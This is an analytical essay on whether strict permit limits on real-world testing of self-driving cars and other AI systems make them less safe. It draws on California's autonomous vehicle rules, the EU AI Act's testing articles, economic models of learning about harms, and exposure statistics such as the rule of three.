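# Can strict limits on real-world testing make eventual AI systems less safe?

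## The argument and the rules it criticises

Governments often require developers to get permission before they test an unfinished product on the public. A company applies to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before testing a self-driving car on the state's streets, and to a medicines regulator before testing a new drug on volunteers. A *field trial* is the use of an unfinished or unapproved system in its real setting to learn how it behaves. A *permit* is official permission for a field trial, usually with conditions on place, scale, supervision or duration.

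Limits on real-world testing exist to protect people while an AI system is still unreliable. Some developers and economists object that strict limits can make the eventual system more dangerous. They argue that engineers make a system safe partly by watching it fail in the real world and fixing what went wrong, and that strict limits prevent them from seeing those failures.

Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, made a simple version of the argument in a newspaper commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Kalra considered allowing driverless cars on the road before they were as good as the average human driver. There would be more crashes at first, but if developers used the early miles to improve the cars quickly, the cars might reach the human standard sooner and save more lives overall. Kalra also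 warned that the public reaction to a crash by a car that was not ready could be strong enough to stop the industry.

A year later, Kalra (2017) explained the mechanism in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. When a human driver makes a mistake, usually only that driver learns from it, whereas a developer can use one car's mistake to correct the software across the whole fleet. The software that perceives the road and chooses what to do improves largely through driving experience, so more miles, and more varied ones, give it more room to improve. But those miles also expose early users and everyone else on the road to the risk that the learning should reduce. Kalra compared the cars to teenage drivers, who need practice to become good but are dangerous while they practise, and who are therefore given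 learner's permits. Requiring the cars to be nearly perfect before widespread use, Kalra wrote, "could prevent them from achieving near perfection in any practical time frame".

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Some failures appear only in real use.
2. The limit really withholds that use.
3. No substitute supplies the same information.
4. Developers would use the data to make the system safer.

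Any one of these can be false while the other three hold.

Airbags support the claim that some failures appear only in real use. In 1977 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, expected them to save about 9,000 lives a year. Kalra reports a later count of 8,369 lives saved in the fourteen years from 1987 to 2001. Early airbags also killed people, because they inflated hard enough to protect an unbelted adult man, as the performance standard required. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to them, and children, old people and small women were most at risk. Airbags are simple enough to test in a laboratory, but their effects still surprised the agency that regulated them, and a self-driving car in city traffic can behave unexpectedly in many more ways.

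But some failures discovered in use could have been found beforehand. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that the American company S.E. Massengill put on sale in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. After the deaths exposed the danger, an American Medical Association laboratory found the poison in the first toxicity test anyone had run. The company could have run the same test before selling the medicine.

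Some limits on testing deprive developers of little experience. Until April 2026 California banned self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from its public roads, which kept out heavy trucks. Texas and Arizona already allowed such trucks, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California lost considerable ground to those states. The ban kept developers from gaining experience on Californian roads, but they could still gain it in other states. California now lets truck developers count up to 400,000 miles driven elsewhere towards the 500,000 they must complete with a human at the wheel.

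Even if a failure appears only in real traffic, engineers may be able to detect it without anyone being hit by a self-driving car. In 2016 Tesla announced that its new cars would run self-driving software in "shadow mode", in which a human drives while the software computes what it would have done, without controlling the car. Engineers then compare the two. Kalra thought this might show in weeks or months what a small test fleet would need decades to show, but added that nobody had yet validated the method.

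Test data improve safety only if developers act on them, and the early evidence that they did is weaker than it looks. Kalra cited Google, whose test cars gave control back to the human about once every 600 miles in late 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later. According to a footnote to the same passage, such "disengagements" are a poor measure of safety because it is unclear what standard of risk the testers apply. California has since stopped collecting disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanies the state's new rules, explains that the reports mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Google's cars probably did get better in 2015, but a disengagement rate can also fall because testers become more relaxed about taking over. Kalra also noted in the RAND commentary that companies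 might make their cars only as safe as the rules required.

### Less safe, or only later

The debate mixes two complaints about limits on real-world testing. One is that they delay the system, so people wait longer for its benefits. The other is that they make the system less safe when it arrives. Only the second bears on whether strict limits can undermine their safety purpose.

A limit on testing might halve the speed at which a developer learns. If a regulator can measure the system's safety and releases it only when it reaches a fixed level, the system arrives later but just as safe. The delay may still do great harm. About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015, and if driverless cars would have saved some of them, a year's delay means more deaths. But those deaths happen in ordinary cars, so they aren't evidence that the driverless car will be less safe.

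Strict limits on trials can make a system less safe at release only if its release doesn't depend reliably on its safety. The release date may be fixed in practice because investors lose patience or a rival launches. The regulator may have too little data to detect rare, serious faults, and so approve a system that has them. Or the trial may be too small to reveal certain failures, however long it runs within the limit. In each case, the first paying customers encounter failures that a larger trial would have found, and they do so without the trial's safeguards. The harm may be temporary, since engineers keep learning after release and may make the system as safe as a larger trial would have made it.

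Kalra's wording covers both timing and eventual safety. The warning about near perfection "in any practical time frame" is mostly about time. Three months later Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a second House committee that choices about when and how to introduce the cars would also affect "how safe they ultimately become". This claim about eventual safety is stronger and needs separate evidence.

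### Exposure and learning

*Exposure* is the amount of real use in which a failure could occur. Engineers count it in miles for cars, in patients for drugs, and in users or hours for software. In statistics, the *rule of three* uses exposure to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If no failure occurs in *n* trials, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a system that failed at a rate of 3/*n* would get through *n* trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the system fails less than about 3% of the time.

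Developers learn little from *unmonitored exposure*, which is real use outside any trial, where harm may go unrecorded or be noticed late. Ordinary car sales largely fit this description. Kalra observes that once a new feature is on the market, the maker receives little information beyond customer feedback and crash reports. Regulators try to learn more through *post-market surveillance*, the collection of reports of harm after a product has been approved and gone on sale. Some studies also have little to do with learning, such as a *seeding trial*, which a company presents as research but runs mainly to get doctors to use its product.

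*Learning by doing* means learning about a technology's harms only by using it, so that more use gives more information. *Learning by waiting* means learning about them through research and the passage of time, without wider use. Critics of limits assume that most of the learning comes from use. Learning by doing is much safer when a deployment is *reversible*, meaning that the developer can withdraw it, and stop its harm, once someone finds a problem. A faulty program that a company can switch off overnight is easier to reverse than a drug that a patient has already taken.

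### California's ladder

California adopted the current version of its rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the three stages in the rules. A manufacturer first tests with a *safety driver*, a person in the vehicle who is ready to take control. It then tests with nobody in the driver's seat, and after that it may apply to deploy the vehicle commercially. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles in each testing stage, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

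These figures are minimums. California's rule requires a developer to drive at least 50,000 miles per phase, so it delays commercial release but also compels field testing. For a light vehicle, the delay from the mileage alone is short, since ten cars that each cover 100 miles a day finish a phase in fifty days.

The regulation, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also allows large fleets in the first phase. An application fee of $3,600 covers ten vehicles and twenty safety drivers, and each further batch of up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers costs $50. The manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and must first test under controlled conditions that imitate each intended setting as closely as practicable. Permits last two years and are renewable. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but only for free. A developer with money can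 therefore do nearly as much supervised testing as it wants, but must forgo revenue from the rides.

The rules have a stronger effect on the variety of testing. A manufacturer must drive its miles throughout the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which it built the system, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. A car meant for a whole city therefore cannot qualify by driving only in one empty suburb at noon. This fits Kalra's point that developers learn more from varied miles. But any of seven later changes, from the level of automation to the days of operation, requires a permit modification, and a light-vehicle maker needs at least 25,000 autonomous miles before it can apply to modify a driverless permit. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing at Inside Global Tech, call this requirement substantial because every modification brings more mileage, more documents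 and a wait for the regulator. This gives some support to the complaint about withheld learning, since a developer that wants to try its driverless cars in new conditions must plan for the delay.

Mileage on this scale cannot prove that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in 17,000 miles, while US roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. California's DMV therefore relies on a second requirement, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers must describe their safety case in every application, and the DMV may have outside experts review it. The DMV treats the safety case as a document that the manufacturer keeps refining over the life of the system, so it can include findings from field trials.

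How strict these rules are depends on the officials who apply them. Before commercial deployment, the department must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", and Inside Global Tech points out that the regulations do not define the phrase. Under the section on reviewing test applications, the department has ten business days to say whether the papers are complete but no deadline for reviewing their substance, so a company could meet every mileage requirement and still wait for a decision.

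### Drugs and software

Drug regulation has similar stages. After laboratory and animal studies, phase 1 tests the drug in a small group, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it in a larger group of patients, commonly a few hundred at most, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and the regulator decides largely on those results. Phase 4 tracks the drug after approval, in ordinary medical practice, where rare and slow harms can appear. Kalra presented this as a model for cars because each phase sets a stricter standard and exposes more people.

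The comparison between cars and drugs is limited because a car company can rewrite its software every week of a trial, while a drug company tests a fixed molecule. If the results are bad, the drug company can change the dose, the warnings or the choice of patients, or abandon the drug. Exposure makes the drug safer to use but doesn't change the drug itself. The claim that more trials would make "the system" safer is therefore about the product in the car industry and about doctors' knowledge in the drug industry.

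Most software needs no permit. A company can send a new version of an app to every customer at once, restrained mainly by its own prudence. Many companies use a *staged release*, in which they first give the new version to a small share of users, called the *canary*, and widen the release only if measurements stay acceptable. They adopted this limit without being required to, which suggests that companies as well as regulators see reason to be cautious about early exposure.

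### The European rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires permission for some software trials. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the terms for field trials of "high-risk" systems outside an official test programme. These systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

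The developer writes a testing plan that covers the trial's aims, method, place, people, period and monitoring, and submits it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval. The trial may run for six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Police trials may skip consent where asking would defeat the test, provided the trial does not harm the subjects. Qualified people must oversee the trial. The developer must report any serious incident and fix the problem at once or, failing that, suspend or end the trial. The developer is also liable for any damage.

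The last item on the list most affects what developers can learn from a trial. It requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. Each output must be open to correction, whereas reversibility usually means that a company can withdraw a whole deployment. The condition suits a program that ranks job applicants, since a recruiter can discard the ranking, but it hardly suits a program that steers a car.

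In July 2026 the European Union loosened the scheme through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation opened Article 60 to AI in another group of regulated products, including medical devices, and created a new article for products under the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, including motor vehicles, trains and aircraft. The real-world testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

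The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* lets each member state decide whether to allow such trials. A state that does so must adopt a framework, notify the European Commission before using it, and require a testing plan agreed between the developer and the authority. The authority's silence no longer counts as approval. The framework must carry over points (d) to (j) of Article 60's conditions, which include the time limit, consent and oversight, but not point (k), which requires reversibility. The recital that introduces the article gives no reason for the omission, but an obvious one is that a driving manoeuvre can't be undone. The consent requirement remains, but it is awkward to apply on a public road. The Act defines a subject as anyone who "participates" in the testing, which includes passengers but may not include pedestrians.

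The recitals on testing justify the change as a way to foster innovation and check that systems conform to the Act. They do not include the argument that more trials will eventually make AI safer. The legal definitions also treat testing as a way to evaluate systems. California defines it as "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what a system can do, and the EU defines it as gathering data and verifying conformity. Critics of limits value trials for what developers learn from them. Developers may well learn from an evaluation too, but if a rule is written only for evaluation, there is no reason under it to allow more exposure than the evaluation requires.

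Proposals for the most capable AI models would require a permit even earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme, modelled on aircraft certification, in which a company would need authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment for each one. The public could use the model only after it had passed. The case for release would therefore rest entirely on pre-release experiments, and the proposal lists designing reliable ones among its main difficulties. If real use provides evidence that those experiments miss, this kind of limit would withhold the most evidence.

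### What a limit can restrict

Strict safety rules can still allow extensive real-world operation. In the 1920s the US Air Mail Service had a strict safety programme for its pilots, aircraft and flights. It recorded one death per 789,000 miles, against one per 13,500 in commercial aviation, a comparison Kalra cites in favour of regulation. Mail planes carried few people, which partly explains the lower death rate, but the gap is nearly sixtyfold. The programme regulated how the mail was flown, and from 1924 the service still ran day and night between New York and San Francisco.

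A limit that reduces a system's exposure to real-world conditions has to restrict at least one of the trial's scale, its location, its duration, the people exposed, and the system's autonomy. Each restriction deprives the developer of different data.

A cap on fleet size makes rare failures harder to detect. A fault that occurs once in ten million miles will probably not show up in a small fleet's first year, however varied its routes. In 2017 a US manufacturer could sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year under each safety-based exemption from federal vehicle standards, and developers wanted that limit raised to 100,000. Kalra thought the jump risky and proposed starting with a small number and raising the cap once those vehicles had proved safe on the road.

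Limits on where a system can be tested prevent developers from learning about conditions found only in the excluded places. California bars driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between sites such as depots and freight terminals. The California DMV intended this rule to protect residential neighbourhoods and school zones. Because it does so by keeping trucks away, developers learn little about how their trucks behave near schools. The department can also restrict the speeds and weather in which the trucks operate when public safety calls for it, which similarly limits what developers can learn.

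A trial limited to employees or consenting adults misses the failures that harm people outside those groups. Early airbags did the most harm to passengers who did not resemble the adult man in the performance standard, and a trial on volunteers of his build could have run for years without finding the fault.

Limits on autonomy work differently, because they interrupt the failure itself. When a safety driver grabs the wheel, they may prevent a crash, but nobody can then observe whether the car would have crashed. Developers can recover some of this information by analysing the incident afterwards and estimating what the car would have done without the intervention. The accuracy of that estimate is limited by how well they model other road users.

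Short trials can miss harms that build up slowly or occur only in certain seasons. A six-month trial that starts in April, for example, includes no icy roads. Kalra also speculated that pedestrians and other drivers might grow careless around cars they expect to stop for them. A short trial might well end before that habit formed.

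## What economic models of learning say about limits

Economists have built formal models of how fast a society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. Most of the models describe a *planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone and decides how widely people may use the technology while its harms are uncertain. The planner's best choice depends heavily on how people discover the harms. Restricting use delays little learning if the harms become apparent with time, but it can prevent anyone from learning about them if they appear only through use.

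These models mostly deal with adoption, meaning ordinary use across an economy. The dispute about permits concerns field trials, which can be much smaller and much more closely monitored. An argument for faster adoption therefore does not automatically support looser permits.

### Harm that time reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model learning by waiting. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

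The planner begins with a probability that a disaster is coming and lowers it as time passes without one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that adoption doesn't affect the pace of learning. They assume this for simplicity but also think it reasonable, since people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

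A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the probability that a disaster is coming, how soon it would arrive, the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and the damage if it couldn't. The least dangerous sectors should switch first. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

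A better technology spreads more slowly in this model because Acemoglu and Lensman make the damage grow with the technology's capability, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. The result depends on the link between damage and capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) repeats the example with constant damage, and adoption becomes much quicker and speeds up with growth.

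Irreversibility matters even more. If every sector could switch back immediately, the expected loss in the adoption rule would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it was more productive.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore show that delay can be wise when harm is hard to undo and waiting is informative. They assume, rather than show, that limits leave learning intact. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about misuse or safe use, but they leave that case to future work.

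### Harm that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examined the opposite case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has only two periods, so readers can work through it by hand.

Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* per period. If the technology is harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner starts with a probability *µ* that the technology is harmful, and discounts second-period payoffs by a factor *δ*, slightly below one. In the first period, a share *x* of the possible users adopt the technology. If it is harmful, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability *x*. That probability is one if everyone adopts the technology, one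 in ten if a tenth of them do, and zero if no one does.

If the planner could learn nothing, the only question would be whether the benefit exceeded the expected damage, so adoption would pay when *µ* is below *b/d*. Learning adds a second reason to adopt. Suppose that adoption is reversible and everyone uses the technology in the first period. That period yields *b − µd* on average. If the technology proves harmful, everyone stops, and the second period yields nothing. If it proves harmless, which has probability *1 − µ*, they continue and gain another *b*. Full adoption therefore pays when

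*b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b > 0*, that is, when *µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)*.

Gans's January 2024 manuscript has *d − δb* in the denominator of its limit for adoption with learning, but the payoff in its proof implies *d + δb*. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 0.25, and adoption with learning is worthwhile when it is below about 0.39. The misprinted formula would put the second limit at 0.61, but full adoption at a probability of 0.5 would have a payoff of −0.55.

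If the probability is 0.3, a planner should accept an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period because the second period is worth 0.63 on average. This is the simplest form of the critics' argument.

Irreversibility changes the answer. Suppose that anyone who adopts in the first period must continue in the second, even if the technology turns out to be harmful. If the planner lets everyone else adopt when no bad news arrives, the total payoff is

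*(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b) · x(1 − x)*.

The second term is the value of learning. It contains *x*, the chance of discovering a harm, multiplied by *1 − x*, the share of people whom the discovery can still protect. Learning is worth nothing if everyone adopts at once, because nobody is left to protect, or if nobody adopts, because the planner discovers nothing. It is worth most when half the population adopts. The first term moves the best share above or below half, depending on whether the planner expects the technology to do good.

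With the same numbers, the best first-period adoption is as follows.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | everyone | everyone | everyone |
| 0.20 | everyone | everyone | 69% |
| 0.27 | nobody | everyone | 45% |
| 0.30 | nobody | everyone | nobody |
| 0.40 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

These figures come from the payoff expression because the manuscript's printed solution for the irreversible case contains further errors. At a probability of 0.2, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner hold back almost a third of the population. At 0.27, learning makes a pessimistic planner adopt a technology that would otherwise be too risky, even though nobody can give it up. Just above 0.28, the best share drops from about 40% to zero because the expected loss becomes too large for the early users and those who join later without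 a warning.

When Gans adds lab learning to the same model, the planner no longer has a reason to adopt early in order to learn. The planner adopts a reversible technology immediately if the benefit already exceeds the expected damage, and otherwise waits one period for the lab results. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy* under the same title, keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. The journal's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes further and says there is "no reason to delay" when only real use can reveal harm. That is true for reversible adoption if the planner isn't too pessimistic, but not in general, as the last column of the table shows.

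### From adoption to trials

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the population that uses the technology. This assumption is convenient, but it builds in the conclusion that small trials are nearly useless. A trial on 1% of the population would have only a 1% chance of revealing a real harm. If the probability of harm is 0.3, the planner would have to expose at least 22% of the population before finding no harm justified continuing.

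In actual trials, the chance of finding a harm that strikes individuals depends on how many people the trial exposes, how common the harm is among them, and how closely the researchers watch. By the rule of three, a trial with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that strikes one user in 10,000. If the product will eventually have 100 million users, the trial covers 0.03% of them. Even a small trial of thalidomide, a sedative that damaged many of the babies exposed to it early in pregnancy, could have been highly informative if it had included pregnant women and followed their children. By contrast, fatal car crashes are so rare per mile that researchers learn about them slowly even from a large fleet.

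Gans's example gives a different result if the trial is small but closely monitored. Suppose it covers 1% of users and detects a real harm 90% of the time. If the probability of harm is 0.3, running the trial and then adopting if it finds nothing is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.43 for immediate full adoption and zero for never adopting. If adoption is irreversible, the trial is still worth about 0.54, although Gans's detection rule would lead the planner to adopt nothing in that case. The trial is worth more than full adoption if it detects a real harm at least three-quarters of the time. So if harm is easy to detect in a small group, the critics have a good case against banning trials but a poor case for wide early use.

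The same numbers show when a ban makes later use less safe and when it only delays use. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.2, low enough that a regulator with no further information would approve the technology. If the regulator bans all use in the first period and then lets everyone use it, the expected damage in the second period is 0.8. If the regulator instead allows the 1% trial first, and can withdraw the technology when the trial finds harm, the expected damage is 0.008 during the trial and 0.08 in the second period. The ban therefore makes later use ten times as dangerous as it would be after the trial. Full early use would make the second period safer still, but the expected damage in the first period would be 0.8.

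At a probability of 0.3, the ban has a different drawback. A regulator who learns nothing will not approve the technology, so the technology harms nobody, but people lose its benefits if it was harmless.

Some harms depend on the share of people using a technology. Gans's example is a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look innocuous but which changes behaviour more broadly once deployed. Generative AI in schools might likewise demotivate students by making assessment harder, but help them over a longer period by offering personalised teaching. A trial in one classroom would reveal little about how schools and employers adjust when every student has the tool. For such effects, Gans's assumption is more realistic than assuming that a small trial is highly informative.

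*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of releasing AI systems whose weights anyone can download, concludes that a selected group of early users can replace broad access only if its coverage and its ways of using the system resemble those of everyone exposed. For example, a trial of a security tool at a few well-staffed companies might miss faults that appear in a small hospital's old network. Outside the formal model, Gans (2024) argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* for more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. This proposal is much narrower than general acceleration and easier to defend.

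### Who chooses the size of the test

A planner wants to learn about harm for everyone's sake, but a company has other reasons to run a trial. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release a system to a limited group before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The model also considers how many people should receive the product while the developer is still learning.

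If *n* people take part in the test, the probability that it produces useful information is *(n/κ)^α*, up to a maximum of one. *κ* is the size of the smallest test certain to be informative, and *α*, which lies between zero and one, sets how quickly that probability falls as the test shrinks. If *α* is 0.5, a test one-hundredth the size of *κ* has a 10% chance of producing useful information. If *α* is 0.1, the chance is 63%. The model can represent both views of field trials. It approaches Gans's assumption when *κ* equals the whole population and *α* is close to one, while a tiny sample is enough when *α* is close to zero.

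Guerreiro and colleagues find that whenever both the developer and the planner would run a limited test, the developer exposes more people. The developer counts its revenue but bears only part of the harm to others, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than the planner about the risk. At intermediate levels of risk, the developer releases to everyone without a test, although the planner would have tested first. After an informative test, the developer may still sell a product that the planner would withdraw. So companies can expose too many people and hold back too little even when they want to learn.

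Making companies pay for damage afterwards would correct this if they agreed with the regulator about the risk. But an optimistic company expects to pay little and releases too much. Charging it in advance for expected damage would work only if the regulator knew the company's beliefs, and the company would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the charge. Companies also can't pay for damage that exceeds their means. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a cap on the number of people in the test, followed by an official decision to approve or withdraw the product. By contrast, Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies and finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. The case for liability is strongest when the company and the regulator agree about the risk, courts can trace the harm to its source, and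 the company can pay.

In recommending a cap, Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator exaggerates the danger, it will set the cap too low, but that cap will still be optimal in the model. So although the proof shows that caps restrain overconfident companies, it can't be used to detect an overcautious regulator.

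Their treatment of irreversible release is also severe, because they give the second period no weight. This removes any reason to test, so the regulator either allows full release at once or forbids it. But a trial can be irreversible for its participants and still protect everyone else. Gans's payoff expression captures this through the share *1 − x* that has not yet adopted, and a permit for a small trial relies on the same fact.

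### A cap that moves

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is learning, or how fast. They warn of "weak optimism", in which each stage without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under a simple tax on development, this can go on so long that the possible loss to society is unbounded. They propose letting the developer experiment freely up to a hard quota, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more.

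Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds time to the model. Information can come from wider use, from waiting, or from both together, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. In each period, the developer chooses how far to scale up the technology and cannot later scale it back. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but gives more weight to gains and less to harms than the regulator does.

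The regulator first works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information. It then makes that path a ceiling and lets the developer choose any pace below it. As evidence arrives, the regulator decides how far the ceiling may rise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer knows and however much it favours risk within the model's assumptions.

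A developer that wants to go faster than the ceiling is held to it, so the regulator gets the path it would have chosen itself. A developer that goes slower must either have seen something discouraging or want to wait for more information. Since the developer is more eager to scale than the regulator, anything that makes it hesitate would have made the regulator hesitate too. In either case, the regulator does at least as well on average as it would by steering the technology with its own information. The rule doesn't penalize going slower, so the developer is also free to act on private warnings.

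Another advantage of the adjustable speed limit is that the regulator won't later want to replace it. Under other rules, a developer might rush or stall to provoke a change of policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only policy that combines this stability with the worst-case guarantee.

This argument supports limits that loosen as evidence of safety builds up. Kalra's proposal to start self-driving cars with a small exemption and raise it as they prove safe comes close to this. The argument doesn't support a quota that stays the same whatever the evidence. It also doesn't support a ban that ignores the value of information, because a regulator choosing the best path would consider what early use could teach. The regulator also needs enough expertise to interpret the evidence and raise the limit in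 time.

Because the guarantee protects against the worst combination of private knowledge and incentives, a developer who correctly knows that its system is safe still has to wait for the regulator to learn this too. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and scaling had taught people a great deal. That record is some evidence for their view, but an absence of disasters also produces weak optimism, so it can't by itself show how far the ceiling should rise.

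### What the models take as given

In all of the main results above, the technology has a fixed level of harm, and people learn what it is. Engineers don't use the data to make the technology less harmful. The models can therefore show that trials prevent the wide use of a bad system, but they can't support the usual claim of self-driving car developers that trials turn a bad system into a good one.

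Koh and Sanguanmoo sketch an extension in which a harmful technology can become safe as people develop remedies. They assume that remedies come no faster at a larger scale, and perhaps more slowly, because widespread harm is harder to mitigate, which gives the regulator another reason to go slowly. A model in which each mile driven improved the software would give a reason to go faster, and the balance would depend on how many early miles the improvement required. Gans makes a related point about spending on protection, such as tools against misinformation. If protection will reduce the damage from a harm, society gains less from using a reversible technology early to discover the harm.

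Badly designed rules can also reduce safety without affecting learning. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. If the regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialists alone, the general-purpose company can invest less in safety and leave them to make up the difference. The specialists then do just enough to meet the standard, and the finished product can be less safe than it would have been with no rule. In a numerical example with three specialists, this happens to two of them, and adding a standard for the general-purpose company prevents it. The harm comes from a rule that is too weak and applies to the wrong firm, so the result doesn't support a general objection to strict rules.

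Most of the models also have a single regulator. In practice, a country that restricts use can learn from accidents elsewhere, as California could learn from trucks in Texas. The country therefore gives up less by setting a limit, but Gans observes that the world also tends to end up with too little learning, because each country would rather others took the risk.

No proof can establish whether use or time reveals the harms of a particular system. Gans expects laboratory tests to carry over best when the process under study stays stable after release, as with many physical products, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. A single system can have both kinds of failure. Engineers may find a car's weak brakes on a closed track, while the careless pedestrians Kalra speculated about may appear only after years of ordinary traffic. A limit on real-world testing could then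 be harmless for one failure and harmful for the other. Deciding which matters more requires knowing how often each failure occurs and how much exposure it takes to see it, and the models take both figures as inputs.

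## How much exposure is needed to show that a system is safe

When failures can be counted per mile, engineers can use simple statistics to calculate how much exposure it takes to see a failure of a given frequency. The exposure needed also depends on the purpose of the trial. A developer can discover a fault if it occurs once while somebody is watching, but proving that failures are rare takes a very long run of driving with hardly any failures. A limit on trials can therefore prevent developers from proving that failures are rare while still allowing plenty of driving in which to discover faults.

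### Discovering a fault

Suppose a fault appears on average once every *m* miles, and every mile is equally risky. The chance that it appears at least once in *n* miles is about *1 − e^(−n/m)*. A fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles has a 39% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles and is nearly certain to appear in a million.

| The fault occurs once per | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles | In 500,000 miles | In 10 million miles |
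|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 miles | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 million miles | 5% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 10 million miles | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 100 million miles | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |

The rule of three, which puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* after *n* miles without a failure, comes from the same formula. A trial has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault if it lasts three times the average distance between occurrences, because the chance that the fault stays hidden is then *e^(−3)*, or about 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death still can't rule out a death rate of 6%.

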